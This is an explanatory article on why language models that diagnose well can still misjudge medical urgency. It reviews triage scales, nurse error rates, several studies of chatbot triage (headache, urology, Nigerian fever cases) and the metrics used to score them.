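# Language models in medical triage: why dependability differs from diagnostic accuracy

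## What is triage, and how does it differ from diagnosis?

Triage means deciding how soon a patient needs care, and where, before anyone knows what is wrong. Nurses do it when patients arrive at the hospital, and telephone services do it by asking a list of questions. Many people now ask a chatbot to do it at home. Triage is separate from diagnosis, and a patient can need an urgent triage decision hours before a diagnosis is made.

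A 45-year-old woman gets a headache while washing up, and within a minute the pain is the worst of her life. Doctors call this a thunderclap headache. It can come from a migraine or from a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding into the space around the brain. Nobody can reliably tell the two apart from the headache alone, but there is little doubt about what she should do. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, reminds doctors that most people with a thunderclap headache have not had a bleed, but still tells them to send anyone with a suspected bleed to an emergency department immediately.

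Roberts, Hirst and Birse (2024), in *Subarachnoid haemorrhage in the emergency department (SHED)*, followed 3,663 adults who came to 88 UK emergency departments with a headache that had peaked within an hour. Doctors found a subarachnoid haemorrhage in 237 of them, or 6.5%. Of the 2,280 patients with a thunderclap headache, 167 had one, about one in 14. All these patients had already decided to come to hospital, so the odds may be lower for someone still at home. A doctor who assumed there was no bleed would be right about 13 times in 14, but would still be wrong to tell the woman to lie down and see how she feels tomorrow, because the risk of a second bleed is highest in the first 24 hours. Waiting also makes the bleed harder to find: brain scans within six hours of onset picked up 98 of 101 haemorrhages, while scans at 18 to 24 hours picked up 9 of 12.

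### Diagnosis, triage and disposition

A diagnosis is an explanation of a patient's health problem that informs later decisions, according to the National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015). Clinicians usually consider several possible diagnoses at once and refine the list as the patient's answers and test results come in.

Triage has to happen before most of those results exist. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) describes its purpose in a hospital as working out who needs immediate evaluation, who can safely wait, and what level of care each person may need, and states that a definitive diagnosis is not the aim. The nurse may have only a one-line complaint and a first set of vital signs, such as pulse, blood pressure and breathing, and asks the few questions whose answers could change the patient's priority.

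Hospitals use triage because patients have to queue. According to a systematic review, *Emergency Department Triage Scales and Their Components*, American emergency departments adopted triage in the 1950s, and a department with no queue doesn't need it. A person at home has a different problem, since she has not joined a queue and wants to know whether she should.

Triage leads to a disposition, which is an action such as staying at home, seeing a doctor within days, or going to the emergency department now. *Key Concepts*, technical documentation for the NHS Pathways triage software in England, describes a disposition as a type of service combined with a time limit. There are many hundreds of them, including speaking to a primary care service within 6 hours and contacting a dental service within 1 hour. The public can use a simpler version, NHS 111 online, by picking one main symptom from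 about 120 topics and answering a series of questions. The NHS tells users that they will not get a diagnosis. The result may be a callback from a nurse, a referral to an emergency department or a family doctor, the address of a pharmacist, or self-care advice.

Hospital staff also use the word more narrowly, for whether a patient is admitted, discharged or transferred. That outcome is a poor guide to how urgent the case was. A patient with dangerously low blood sugar needs treatment within minutes but may go home the same day.

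### Two scales

In the United States, 94% of emergency departments sort arriving patients with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). Two emergency physicians, Richard Wuerz and David Eitel, devised the index in 1998. The nurse works through a fixed series of questions, starting with whether the patient needs a lifesaving intervention right now. If not, the nurse considers whether the situation is high-risk, or whether the patient is newly confused or in severe pain or distress. If none of these applies, the nurse estimates how many kinds of hospital resource the patient will probably need.

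| ESI level | What puts a patient there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs a lifesaving intervention immediately | Severe allergic reaction, unresponsiveness |
| 2 | High risk of getting worse, new confusion, or severe pain or distress | Thunderclap headache, signs of a stroke |
| 3 | Stable, will need two or more kinds of resource | Blood tests and an X-ray |
| 4 | Stable, will need one kind of resource | A cut that needs stitches |
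| 5 | Stable, will need none | A repeat prescription |

The nurse counts resources by type, so two different blood tests are one resource. Tablets and crutches do not count. Before settling on level 3, 4 or 5, the nurse looks at the vital signs. If an adult's pulse is above 100, for instance, the nurse reconsiders and may move the patient to a more urgent level.

Levels 1 and 2 of the ESI thus reflect danger, while the lower three rank stable patients by how much work their care will probably take. Pain alone has little effect on the level. A patient who rates the pain of an injured limb at ten out of ten can still wait, with ice and painkillers, as long as the limb's nerves and blood supply are intact. The ESI also doesn't set a maximum wait for each level, unlike the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales.

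People at home need something coarser. The scale in recent tests of health chatbots has four steps, which Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, list as follows:

- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

The boundaries between these steps are not sharp. Two neighbouring steps were both acceptable answers for 24 of the 60 written cases that Fraile Navarro and colleagues reused from an earlier test. The levels of the two scales also have no fixed equivalents, because the four-step scale helps a person decide whether to come in, while the ESI ranks people who have already arrived. For example, the woman with the headache is a D at home and a level 2 at the triage desk.

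### Two kinds of error

A missed emergency (in statistics, a false negative) is a patient who needs emergency care but is not sent to it. A false alarm (a false positive) is a patient who is sent to emergency care without needing it.

Under-triage and over-triage are broader terms for any answer that is less or more urgent than the reference standard, which is the judgement, record or outcome against which researchers score the answer. Every missed emergency is under-triage, but many cases of under-triage are milder, such as telling someone to see a doctor in a few weeks when two days would have been right. A nurse who assigns level 2 to a patient who belonged in level 1 has also under-triaged the patient without missing an emergency.

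A missed emergency is worse than a false alarm mainly because it keeps the patient away from the clinicians who could discover the mistake. By the time her symptoms make it obvious, the damage may be permanent. After a false alarm, clinicians can examine her, find nothing and send her home.

False alarms also burden patients and hospitals, though. In the headache study, 1,039 patients whose first scan showed no bleed then had a lumbar puncture, in which a doctor draws fluid from the lower spine through a needle. At least 1,008 of those tests were negative. Over-triage also takes staff, beds and monitors away from other patients, which can lengthen the wait for someone with a real emergency.

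Reducing missed cases tends to increase false alarms, and vice versa. Roberts and colleagues also tested the Ottawa rule, a checklist meant to spare some headache patients a scan. It flagged 98.3% of the patients with a bleed but cleared only 8.1% of those without one.

### Three uses of a language model

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Its makers then train it further to answer questions and hold a conversation. It has no instruments, so it works from the words, numbers or pictures people give it. When someone asks about a headache, it may reply with a likely cause, advice on what to do, or both.

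Whether anyone else can catch a chatbot's bad answer depends on who is asking. A member of the public who types in symptoms has nobody to check the reply. She decides which details to mention and whether to act on the answer. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* cites a figure of 16% of US adults who consult a chatbot for health advice at least monthly. Some services now cater to this use. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, describes one of them, ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 and which invites users to upload their medical records.

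A clinician who wants a second opinion is in a much safer position. She has examined the patient and can compare the model's answer with her own judgement. She also controls what information the model receives. Ranji, who directs a centre for diagnostic excellence at the University of California, San Francisco, points out in a commentary that models diagnose accurately in simulated studies when they receive a structured summary of the case, and clinicians are trained to write such summaries. He therefore expects models to help clinicians, but he advises patients not to rely on public models for diagnosis or triage.

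Hospitals could also have a model propose an ESI level for each arriving patient, which the triage nurse would check. She has the patient in front of her, can overrule the proposal, and can change the level later if the patient gets worse in the waiting room. How reliably she catches errors will depend on how busy she is. Zhu and colleagues built a test for this kind of work from the records of 4,041 emergency visits. One model plays the triage clinician and has to ask for the information it needs, while another plays the patient and may reveal only what the record supports. The models that did well at drawing out information were not consistently the ones that did well at assigning the level or explaining it.

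### How often nurses get it wrong

Judging these programs requires a human baseline. The largest comes from *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023), which examined 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 emergency departments in the Kaiser Permanente Northern California health system between 2016 and 2020. By its count, the triage level was wrong in 32.2% of visits, with 28.9% over-triaged and 3.3% under-triaged.

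These figures depend heavily on how the team defined a mistake. Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses agreed on a ranking of treatments by how critical they are, then wrote rules that compare the triage level a patient was given on arrival with the care she went on to receive. A patient at level 3 counts as under-triaged if she later needed one of the more critical treatments, such as a breathing machine, while a patient at level 2 does only if she needed a lifesaving intervention within an hour of arrival. A patient at either level counts as over-triaged if she used fewer than two kinds of resource. When clinicians reviewed 200 records without knowing how the rules had classified them, they agreed with the rules 96% of the time.

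Because these rules rely on hindsight, they can count a careful nurse's sound decision as an error. Suppose the woman with the thunderclap headache gets level 2, as the current handbook directs, has a single brain scan that shows nothing, and goes home. Under these rules she was over-triaged. Some of the 28.9% must be decisions like this, correct given what anyone could have known at the time. The count also depends on what doctors order, since an extra blood test can change a patient's classification from over-triaged to correctly triaged. When Sax and colleagues kept only the errors they considered meaningful, such as a level 3 patient who used no resources at all, over-triage fell to about 7% of visits and under-triage to about 1%.

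The low rate of under-triage also needs careful interpretation, because it is a share of all visits and most visitors to an emergency department are not critically ill. Of the patients who turned out to need critical treatment, nurses had assigned only 65.9% to level 1 or 2. The rest included stroke patients who needed clot-dissolving drugs but had been waiting at level 4. Black patients also had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage than white patients, after adjustment for other characteristics.

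The measured rate of mistriage depends on how it is defined, and earlier ESI studies reported rates from 12% to 45%. Sax and colleagues studied only adults and a version of the index that has since changed. They did not track patients' outcomes, so their figures show how often errors occurred but not any resulting harm.

For a chatbot that misses some share of emergencies, the 65.9% is the closer human comparison, because the denominator of the 3.3% also includes patients with minor injuries such as sprained wrists. The comparison is still loose, because the nurses could see the patient and take a pulse, and the people they under-triaged were already in a hospital.

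## Why can a model name the disease and still misjudge the urgency?

Language models have become very good at diagnosis. In October 2026, the journal *Science* published a study of the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), software that takes a language model through a case one question or test at a time. It correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a second set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

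The physicians worked alone, and a team of specialists might have done better, but the difference is still large. However, these scores measure diagnostic accuracy, and a triage nurse has to judge how urgently each patient needs care.

### What a diagnostic score counts

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the same test. Each case opens with two or three sentences about the patient. The physician or program can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to a single final diagnosis. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and releases findings only on request. If someone orders a test that the patient's real doctors never ran, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because replying "not available" would hint that the line of inquiry was wrong.

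Another model then grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct, and a 4 means the core disease is right and the patient's care would stay largely the same. When physicians graded a sample of the answers, they disagreed with the model in only five cases, mostly because they found its grades too strict.

In the test by Nori and colleagues, an answer counts as correct if it would lead to roughly the right treatment. They measured accuracy and the estimated cost of visits and tests, but nothing in the scoring depends on time. One of their cases concerns a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and bleeding around a tonsil. A program could start with ten questions about her travels and pets before asking about the bleeding, and it would lose no marks for the order. She is also already in a hospital bed when the case begins, so somebody else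 has made the triage decision.

The design of MAI-DxO suits diagnostic puzzles. In the 2025 version, one language model plays five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and the second picks the tests that best distinguish between the top candidates. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth vetoes expensive tests that will probably add little, and the fifth checks the output for consistency. None is specifically assigned to ask which possible disease would do the most harm if missed, which is often the first question in triage.

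Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes another *Science* study, from April 2026, that came closer to triage. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI reasoning model real cases from the hospital's emergency department and graded its diagnoses at three stages, starting with triage. The model matched doctors and often beat them. But even at the triage stage, the researchers were grading its diagnosis rather than its judgment of urgency.

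### The likeliest cause and the most dangerous one

Suppose 100 people have the same sudden headache. Ninety-five have something harmless and five have a brain bleed, a rate close to the 6.5% in the UK headache study. A program that always names the most likely cause will label all 100 headaches harmless, so it will be right 95% of the time while missing every bleed.

Suppose all five patients with a bleed share a warning sign with 30 of the others. The table compares three ways of advising the 100 patients. Sending someone to hospital counts as diagnosing a bleed, and keeping someone at home counts as diagnosing a harmless headache.

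| Advice | Correct diagnoses | Bleeds missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays at home | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Everyone goes to the emergency department | 5 | 0 | 95 |
| Only patients with the warning sign go | 70 | 0 | 30 |

Keeping everyone at home produces the highest share of correct diagnoses, and using the warning sign produces a much lower share, but most people would still prefer a policy that uses the warning sign.

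The program that keeps everyone at home has the odds right, since a harmless headache is 19 times as likely as a bleed for any one of these patients. But to turn those odds into advice, somebody has to decide how likely a bleed must be before a patient is told to seek care. That decision depends on how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed bleed, which diagnostic skill can't determine.

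Researchers often give a model credit if the right disease appears anywhere on a list of possibilities, which can completely hide poor judgment of urgency. If 100 patients each have a migraine, a tension headache or a brain bleed, a model could score 100% by listing all three conditions for every patient, but nobody could use that list to decide who should go to hospital.

Urgency can also be unclear even when the diagnosis is certain. Someone with asthma can use her inhaler at home if she is slightly wheezy, but needs emergency care if she is too breathless to finish a sentence.

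Urgency also depends on how quickly symptoms change. Suppose two people with pneumonia are both short of breath on the stairs. One has been like this for four days and is slowly improving, while the other was well at breakfast. Their symptoms at noon might look identical, but the second person could be in serious trouble by evening.

A model can also misjudge urgency when it lacks a fact that nobody has collected yet. Before anyone asks about the warning sign, each of the 100 headache patients has a 5% chance of a bleed. Asking splits them into 35 who have the sign, each with a one in seven chance of a bleed, and 65 who don't, with no chance. A program that treats an unasked question as a "no" would put all 100 in the safe group. A careful nurse would ask, and if she couldn't get an answer, she would keep treating a bleed as possible.

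### A thousand simulated headaches

In *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, Auger and Scott (2026) tested what happens when such facts are missing. They created 1,000 imaginary patients, divided evenly among 33 causes of headache and facial pain. Each patient's symptoms met the standard criteria for the disease, and the other details were random but plausible. A scripted doctor asked the questions in the same words every time. A language model wrote the patients' answers, which could be rambling, guarded, stoical or in broken English.

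Auger and Scott then varied how much the doctor found out. In a complete consultation, the doctor covered everything needed for the diagnosis, from a pool of 40 clinical features. Other consultations covered 80%, 60%, 40% or 20% (eight features). They gave the transcripts to GPT-5.2, OpenAI's state-of-the-art reasoning model at the time, and to the smaller GPT-5-mini. Each model listed the possible diagnoses and made decisions about scans, a lumbar puncture and two drugs. It also chose one of four next steps: the emergency department immediately, a review within 48 hours, a routine appointment in one to six months, or self-care with no appointment.

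Seven of the conditions can kill or blind a patient. They include subarachnoid haemorrhage, meningitis and giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness. Auger and Scott counted the triage as unsafe when a model recommended a routine appointment or self-care for a patient with one of these conditions.

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| True diagnosis on the list, complete history | 97.5% | 84.9% |
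| Unsafe triage of emergencies, complete history | 7.0% | 9.3% |
| Unsafe triage of emergencies, 20% of the history | 42.9% | 54.8% |
| Declined to decide on a scan or lumbar puncture, complete history | 5.2% | 3.5% |
| Declined to decide on a scan or lumbar puncture, 20% of the history | 13.8% | 7.2% |

With complete histories, GPT-5.2, the larger model, put the true diagnosis on its list 97.5% of the time but gave unsafe advice in 7.0% of emergencies. That was only 3 of 43 patients, so the real rate of unsafe advice could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 16%. The 54.8% figure isn't comparable with the 97.5%, because it is the smaller model's score with a fifth of the history.

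The result for sparse histories is much harder to explain by chance. GPT-5.2's 42.9% is 18 of 42 patients, and even the lower end of the confidence interval is 28.6%.

Some of this was also a failure of diagnosis. With 20% of the history, the models listed subarachnoid haemorrhage for no more than half of the patients who had one, and they did no better with meningitis. They never missed an ordinary migraine or a tension headache, regardless of how much history they had. With less information, they kept listing common harmless causes but left out dangerous ones. Nor did they list more possibilities to reflect the greater uncertainty. GPT-5.2 gave an average of about 5.3 with both the complete history and 20% of it.

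In other cases the models named the danger and still advised against testing for it. Doctors typically do a lumbar puncture when a suspected haemorrhage began between 12 hours and 14 days earlier. When given 40% of the history or less, both models advised against the procedure for every such patient, including those for whom they had listed a haemorrhage as a possible diagnosis. The number of patients was small, since only about 30 of the 1,000 had a haemorrhage.

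The study design may have made this gap wider than it would be in ordinary use. Auger and Scott asked each question separately so that one answer could not influence the next. A model therefore answered the question about the lumbar puncture without access to the list in which it had included a haemorrhage. A doctor who has just written down "subarachnoid haemorrhage" can see those words when she decides what to do. A chatbot might do better if it had to list the dangerous possibilities before giving advice.

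For triage, the models also had to pick one of the four next steps and could not ask for more information. For scans and lumbar punctures, they could answer that it was inappropriate to decide, but they seldom did, even with most of the history missing. The 54.8% is the result of the forced triage choice, and in a live conversation GPT-5-mini might have asked another question first. But two of the four options were cautious, and it chose neither in more than half of these emergencies.

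Every transcript ended by stating that the patient's neurological examination was normal. This finding is mildly reassuring, and it was one of very few facts in the shortest transcripts. It may have pushed some answers towards self-care.

The scoring was lenient in counting a review within 48 hours as safe for all seven conditions. That delay may be reasonable for some brain tumours, but it is too long for a subarachnoid haemorrhage. The share of patients who should have been sent straight to hospital but were not may well be higher than the unsafe rates in the table.

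Auger and Scott suggest that a clinician who is short of facts thinks of the worst case first, while a language model falls back on whatever is statistically common and treats a symptom nobody mentioned as absent. This explanation fits the shrinking share of dangerous diagnoses on the lists, but it remains a conjecture because no clinicians read the same transcripts. A doctor with eight facts and a normal examination might also have sent some of these patients home.

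The unsafe rate covers only emergencies, so a model that sent every headache patient to hospital would have a rate of zero. GPT-5.2 made errors in both directions when deciding on MRI scans. It failed to recommend one for 18.8% of patients with a brain tumour, but recommended one for 20% of younger patients with a typical migraine. To reduce both kinds of error, the model would have to get better at telling these two groups apart, not just become more cautious.

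GPT-5.2 also gave unsafe advice more often to women with an emergency (23.5%) than to men with one (7.3%). GPT-5-mini showed a smaller difference in the same direction, which could be due to chance.

### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had the right diagnosis among its first three guesses for 88% of 48 short written cases but judged the urgency correctly for only 71%. Members of the public with internet access judged urgency correctly for 74% of the cases, and primary care physicians for 91.3%. Sorich reports in *The Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Frontier Large Language Models* that by 2024 three newer models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, together reached 98.6% for diagnosis and 92.4% for urgency on the same cases.

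How far triage lags behind diagnosis in these results depends on how the answers are scored. The 98.6% score for diagnosis counts a case as correct if any of the model's three guesses is right. If only the first guess counts, the score drops to 86.8%, which is lower than the models' score for triage. The triage scoring was also lenient, because Sorich asked only whether a case was urgent. Going to the emergency department and seeing a doctor within a day both counted as urgent, so a model that told a patient with a brain bleed to see her family doctor tomorrow would have been marked correct. The models also saw their own three diagnoses before they judged the urgency, which Auger and Scott did not allow.

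The gap between diagnosis and triage reappears when models must choose among more levels of urgency. *Diagnosis and Triage Performance of Contemporary Large Language Models on Short Clinical Vignettes* (2025) reports a test that Xu, Zhao and Huang ran in March 2025 on eight models, including OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0. They used 48 vignettes, each under 50 words long and written in simple language. For each vignette, the models had to name the most likely diagnosis and choose between emergency care, a doctor within a day, a doctor within a week, and self-care. The best models came close to primary care physicians at diagnosis but found triage harder. Most of the triage mistakes were false alarms or milder over-triage, but the models sometimes recommended waiting when a patient had an acute problem.

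Xu, Zhao and Huang then gave each model 47 of the vignettes with the answers before asking about the remaining one. Diagnosis and triage scores both rose, and triage improved more. The advice also became more cautious, with fewer dangerous delays and more unnecessary urgency. However, the 48 cases were split evenly between the four triage levels, so a model that counted the 47 answers could in principle have worked out the remaining case's level by elimination. No model showed signs of doing this, but the possibility makes the improvement harder to interpret.

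In both vignette tests the models tended to rate cases as too urgent, but with sparse headache histories GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini often rated emergencies as not urgent enough. The difference probably has a lot to do with how the details were selected. A clinician chooses what goes into a vignette, so even a short one usually includes the detail that makes the case an emergency, whereas Auger and Scott removed details at random. Dominic King, a doctor who runs the health unit at Microsoft AI, described the same difficulty: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary" (Lapid, 2026, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*).

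The headache study also suggests how much a stronger model helps. With complete histories, GPT-5.2 beat GPT-5-mini by almost 13 percentage points at diagnosis, but their triage results differed by only one patient. With a fifth of the history, GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe triage was 12 points lower than GPT-5-mini's, but 36 points higher than its own rate with complete histories. For these two models, getting a fuller history mattered more than choosing the better model. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may handle missing information differently.

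MAI-DxO is more promising in this respect because it can request missing information. It is still unknown whether it requests the right information soon enough to sort patients by urgency. Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess plan to test it on triage in emergency department waiting rooms, Lapid reports. Patients will use the system directly, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. Microsoft had not given a start date when it announced the study, according to EconoTimes.

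## How is triage performance measured?

Most measures of triage performance start from a two-by-two table of whether the patient has an emergency and whether the model sends her to the emergency department. Each answer is therefore a caught emergency, a missed emergency, a false alarm, or a correctly identified non-emergency.

### One table, five measures

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about their symptoms, and 20 of them have an emergency. Model A sends 59 people to the emergency department, including 10 of those 20. Model B sends 215, including 19 of the 20.

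| | Emergency | No emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: go now | 10 | 49 | 59 |
| Model A: no need to go | 10 | 931 | 941 |
| Model B: go now | 19 | 196 | 215 |
| Model B: no need to go | 1 | 784 | 785 |

Five standard measures come from these counts. The last column adds a program that never sends anyone.

| Measure | Definition | Model A | Model B | Never sends anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
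| Accuracy | Correct answers among all 1,000 people | 94.1% | 80.3% | 98.0% |
| Sensitivity | "Go now" answers among the 20 emergencies | 50% | 95% | 0% |
| Specificity | "No need to go" answers among the 980 others | 95% | 80% | 100% |
| Positive predictive value | Emergencies among those told to go | 16.9% | 8.8% | Undefined |
| Negative predictive value | Non-emergencies among those told not to go | 98.9% | 99.9% | 98.0% |

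Model A is more accurate than Model B, and the program that sends nobody is more accurate than both, as it was with the 100 headaches. When emergencies are this rare, accuracy mostly reflects how a model treats people who have nothing urgent. Sensitivity and specificity measure performance separately for people with and without emergencies. Model B catches nine more emergencies than Model A and raises 147 more false alarms.

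The predictive values are closer to what a patient wants to know once she has the advice. If Model B's advice is to go, she has about a one in 11 chance of a real emergency. That is slightly higher than the one in 14 risk of a bleed among the UK patients with thunderclap headaches, whom doctors don't send home to wait. Model A's negative predictive value is 98.9%, but 98% of the users had no emergency to begin with, so its advice to stay at home is only slightly reassuring.

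Predictive values and accuracy also depend on how common emergencies are. If 500 of the 1,000 people had an emergency, and both models kept the same sensitivity and specificity, Model B's positive predictive value would rise from 8.8% to 82.6%. Its accuracy would be 87.5% and Model A's would be 72.5%, reversing their accuracy ranking.

### The program that always escalates

Test sets often contain a far higher proportion of emergencies than a chatbot would see in ordinary use, because a realistic mix would require thousands of cases to include a useful number of emergencies. As a result, a program that never sends anyone to emergency care scores badly, as it should, but one that sends everyone scores better than it would on a realistic mix.

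For *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 vignettes about conditions such as testicular torsion, in which a testicle twists and loses its blood supply. Six chatbots, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, answered each one three times in Chinese, choosing in effect between the emergency department, a routine outpatient visit and watching the symptoms at home. Since 25 of the 50 patients needed the emergency department, a program that sent everyone there would have an accuracy of 50% and a sensitivity of 100%.

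The chatbots' sensitivity ranged from 93.3% to 100%, which alone is no better than a program that sends everyone to the emergency department. More impressively, they also correctly kept out 96% to 100% of the patients who didn't need emergency care. They did worse on the two milder levels, and the weakest chatbot recognised only 51.5% of the cases that a patient could watch at home.

Whatever the case mix, a model's score is easier to interpret next to the score of a program that gives everyone the same answer. *HerHealthEval* (2026), a test on messages about women's health in English, French and Arabic, makes this comparison for accuracy, using the most common answer as the baseline. It also reports that the four versions of the model tested classified as routine 60.5% to 71.8% of the messages from patients who should have seen a doctor.

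None of these measures covers the rest of the reply. In one of the urology vignettes, a man's foreskin had been stuck behind the swollen head of his penis for four hours, and the colour suggested that the blood supply was failing. Kimi and DeepSeek correctly told him to go to the emergency department, but also gave him detailed instructions for forcing the swelling down and pulling the foreskin back into place himself. Both replies counted as correct triage, even though both urologists who rated them judged the instructions unsafe because repeated attempts could delay his treatment.

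### More than two levels

Most triage scales have three to five levels. The simplest measure of a model's performance is exact agreement, the share of cases in which the model chose the same level as the reference standard. Exact agreement treats all errors alike, so researchers usually also report the shares of under-triage and over-triage.

Under-triage rates are more informative when researchers calculate them separately for each level of urgency, as Zhu and colleagues do. In the Kaiser Permanente study, Sax and colleagues found an under-triage rate of 3.3% across all visits but 60.9% among patients who needed a lifesaving intervention within an hour of arriving. Of these patients, 46.8% were assigned to level 2 and 14.1% to level 3 or lower.

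An overall rate can also mix serious errors with mild ones. In the urology test, Alibaba's Qwen under-triaged the patient in 5 of its 150 answers, and Claude did so in 13. In all five of its errors, Qwen told a patient who needed outpatient care to stay at home, whereas five of Claude's errors involved emergencies.

Researchers sometimes count errors of two or more levels separately. Zhu and colleagues define "catastrophic" under-triage as assigning level 4 or 5 to a patient whose recorded level was 1 or 2. This definition excludes a two-level error from level 1 to level 3. It also excludes all single-level errors, although at the top of a scale one level can determine whether a patient is treated within the hour or the next day.

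### A safety score that every model passed

*IyàwóBench* (Gabriel, Olawuyi et al., 2026) tests language models on triage for primary health centres in Nigeria, where community health workers see most of the patients. It has 200 artificial vignettes of people with fever, based on statistics from 1,200 real visits. The causes range from uncomplicated malaria to meningitis and sepsis. For each patient, a model must choose whether to refer her to hospital within the hour ("refer now"), refer her the same day ("refer today") or treat her at the health centre ("treat here").

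The "safety score" was the share of the 100 refer-now patients for whom a model did not answer "treat here". All six models scored 100%. Two of them rarely used any of the three required phrases and matched the correct level in only 1.0% and 0.5% of cases, but replies without a required phrase counted as safe because they were not "treat here". *HerHealthEval* leaves such replies out of its triage rates and reports them separately.

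A few months later, *IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) tested three models on the same cases and added a strict score, which counts only "refer now" as correct for patients who should be referred now. The table shows how the models triaged the patients.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer-now patients kept at the health centre | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
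| Refer-now patients downgraded to "today" | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 77 of 100 |
| Refer-today patients upgraded to "now" | 51 of 60 | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Refer-today patients kept at the health centre | 4 of 60 | 21 of 60 | 29 of 60 |
| Treat-here patients referred to hospital | 19 of 40 | 9 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Exact agreement | 63% | 68% | 46% |

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta that can run on cheap hardware, referred all 100 emergencies to hospital, but only 23 of them immediately. Its sensitivity was therefore 100% on the lenient measure, which counts any referral, and 23% on the strict measure, which counts only immediate referral. Some of the other 77 patients had meningitis or sepsis, for which a delay of several hours can be fatal.

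A program that always answered "refer today" would get a lenient score of 100%, and so would one that always answered "refer now". The second program would also have an exact agreement of 50%, higher than Llama 3.1 8B's. The other two models passed the strict test, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 51 of the 60 refer-today patients to hospital at once, and Llama 3.3 70B sent 34.

In the urology test, Claude gave reasonable-sounding advice that was wrong by one level and would have passed under a lenient score. The patient, a 58-year-old man with diabetes, had a low fever and numbness and swelling between his genitals and anus. These can be early signs of Fournier gangrene, a fast-spreading infection that destroys tissue. Claude attributed the numbness partly to diabetic nerve damage and recommended a routine appointment "today or tomorrow". It advised going to the emergency department only if his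 temperature passed 38.5 °C, the swelling spread or he developed substantial pain.

### Weighted kappa

Many triage studies summarise a whole scale in one number, Cohen's kappa. It measures agreement after correcting for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the reference standard in 46% of the Nigerian cases. A program that gave each answer as often as the model did, but at random, would agree in about 29%, so the model's kappa is about 0.24. A program that gives every patient the same answer has a kappa of 0 whatever the case mix, but its accuracy can be high if that answer is usually correct.

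Weighted kappa also accounts for the size of each error. With linear weights, a two-level error counts twice as much as a one-level error, and with quadratic weights it counts four times as much. *A multi-national observational study on the concordance between the translational triage tool and routine triage* argues for quadratic weights, because moving a patient from red to yellow is less serious than from red to green.

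That argument is sound but incomplete, because quadratic weights penalize small errors so lightly that a model can make many of them and still score fairly well. On the Nigerian cases, Llama 3.1 8B downgraded no emergencies by two levels, so its quadratic kappa is between 0.56 and 0.58, more than twice its unweighted kappa. Many readers would interpret that as moderate agreement and not realize that the model had downgraded 77% of the emergencies. *Performance of a three-level triage scale in live triage encounters*, a study from Hong Kong, reports both the weighted and the unweighted kappa, so readers can at least see the difference.

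Mirhaghi (2015), in *Comment on Alquraini et al*, raises the related objection that weighted kappa makes hospital triage scales look more reliable than they are. It gives most weight to disagreements between extreme levels, which are rare because few patients are critically ill or entirely non-urgent. Most disagreements are between neighbouring levels, where the penalty is small.

Kappa also does not account for the direction of an error. If a patient should be referred today, keeping her at the health centre is penalised exactly as much as sending her to hospital immediately.

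### Macro-F1

Computer scientists often prefer a measure called macro-F1. It starts with two quantities for each level of urgency. Precision is the share of the model's answers at that level that were right, and recall is the share of patients who belonged at that level whom the model put there. For emergencies, these are the positive predictive value and the sensitivity. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

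Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the triage levels, with each level weighted equally. A model therefore can't get a high score just by doing well on the most common level. But this also means that telling self-care from a routine appointment counts as much as recognising an emergency.

*Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) used macro-F1 as its main measure on 300 messages that patients had sent to an online medical service. For each message, the models chose self-care, a routine visit, a review by a clinician within 24 to 48 hours, or emergency care. Some models had 12 worked examples in their instructions.

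| | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 0.464 | 0.404 |
| F1 for self-care | 0.664 | 0.546 |
| F1 for a routine visit | 0.477 | 0.311 |
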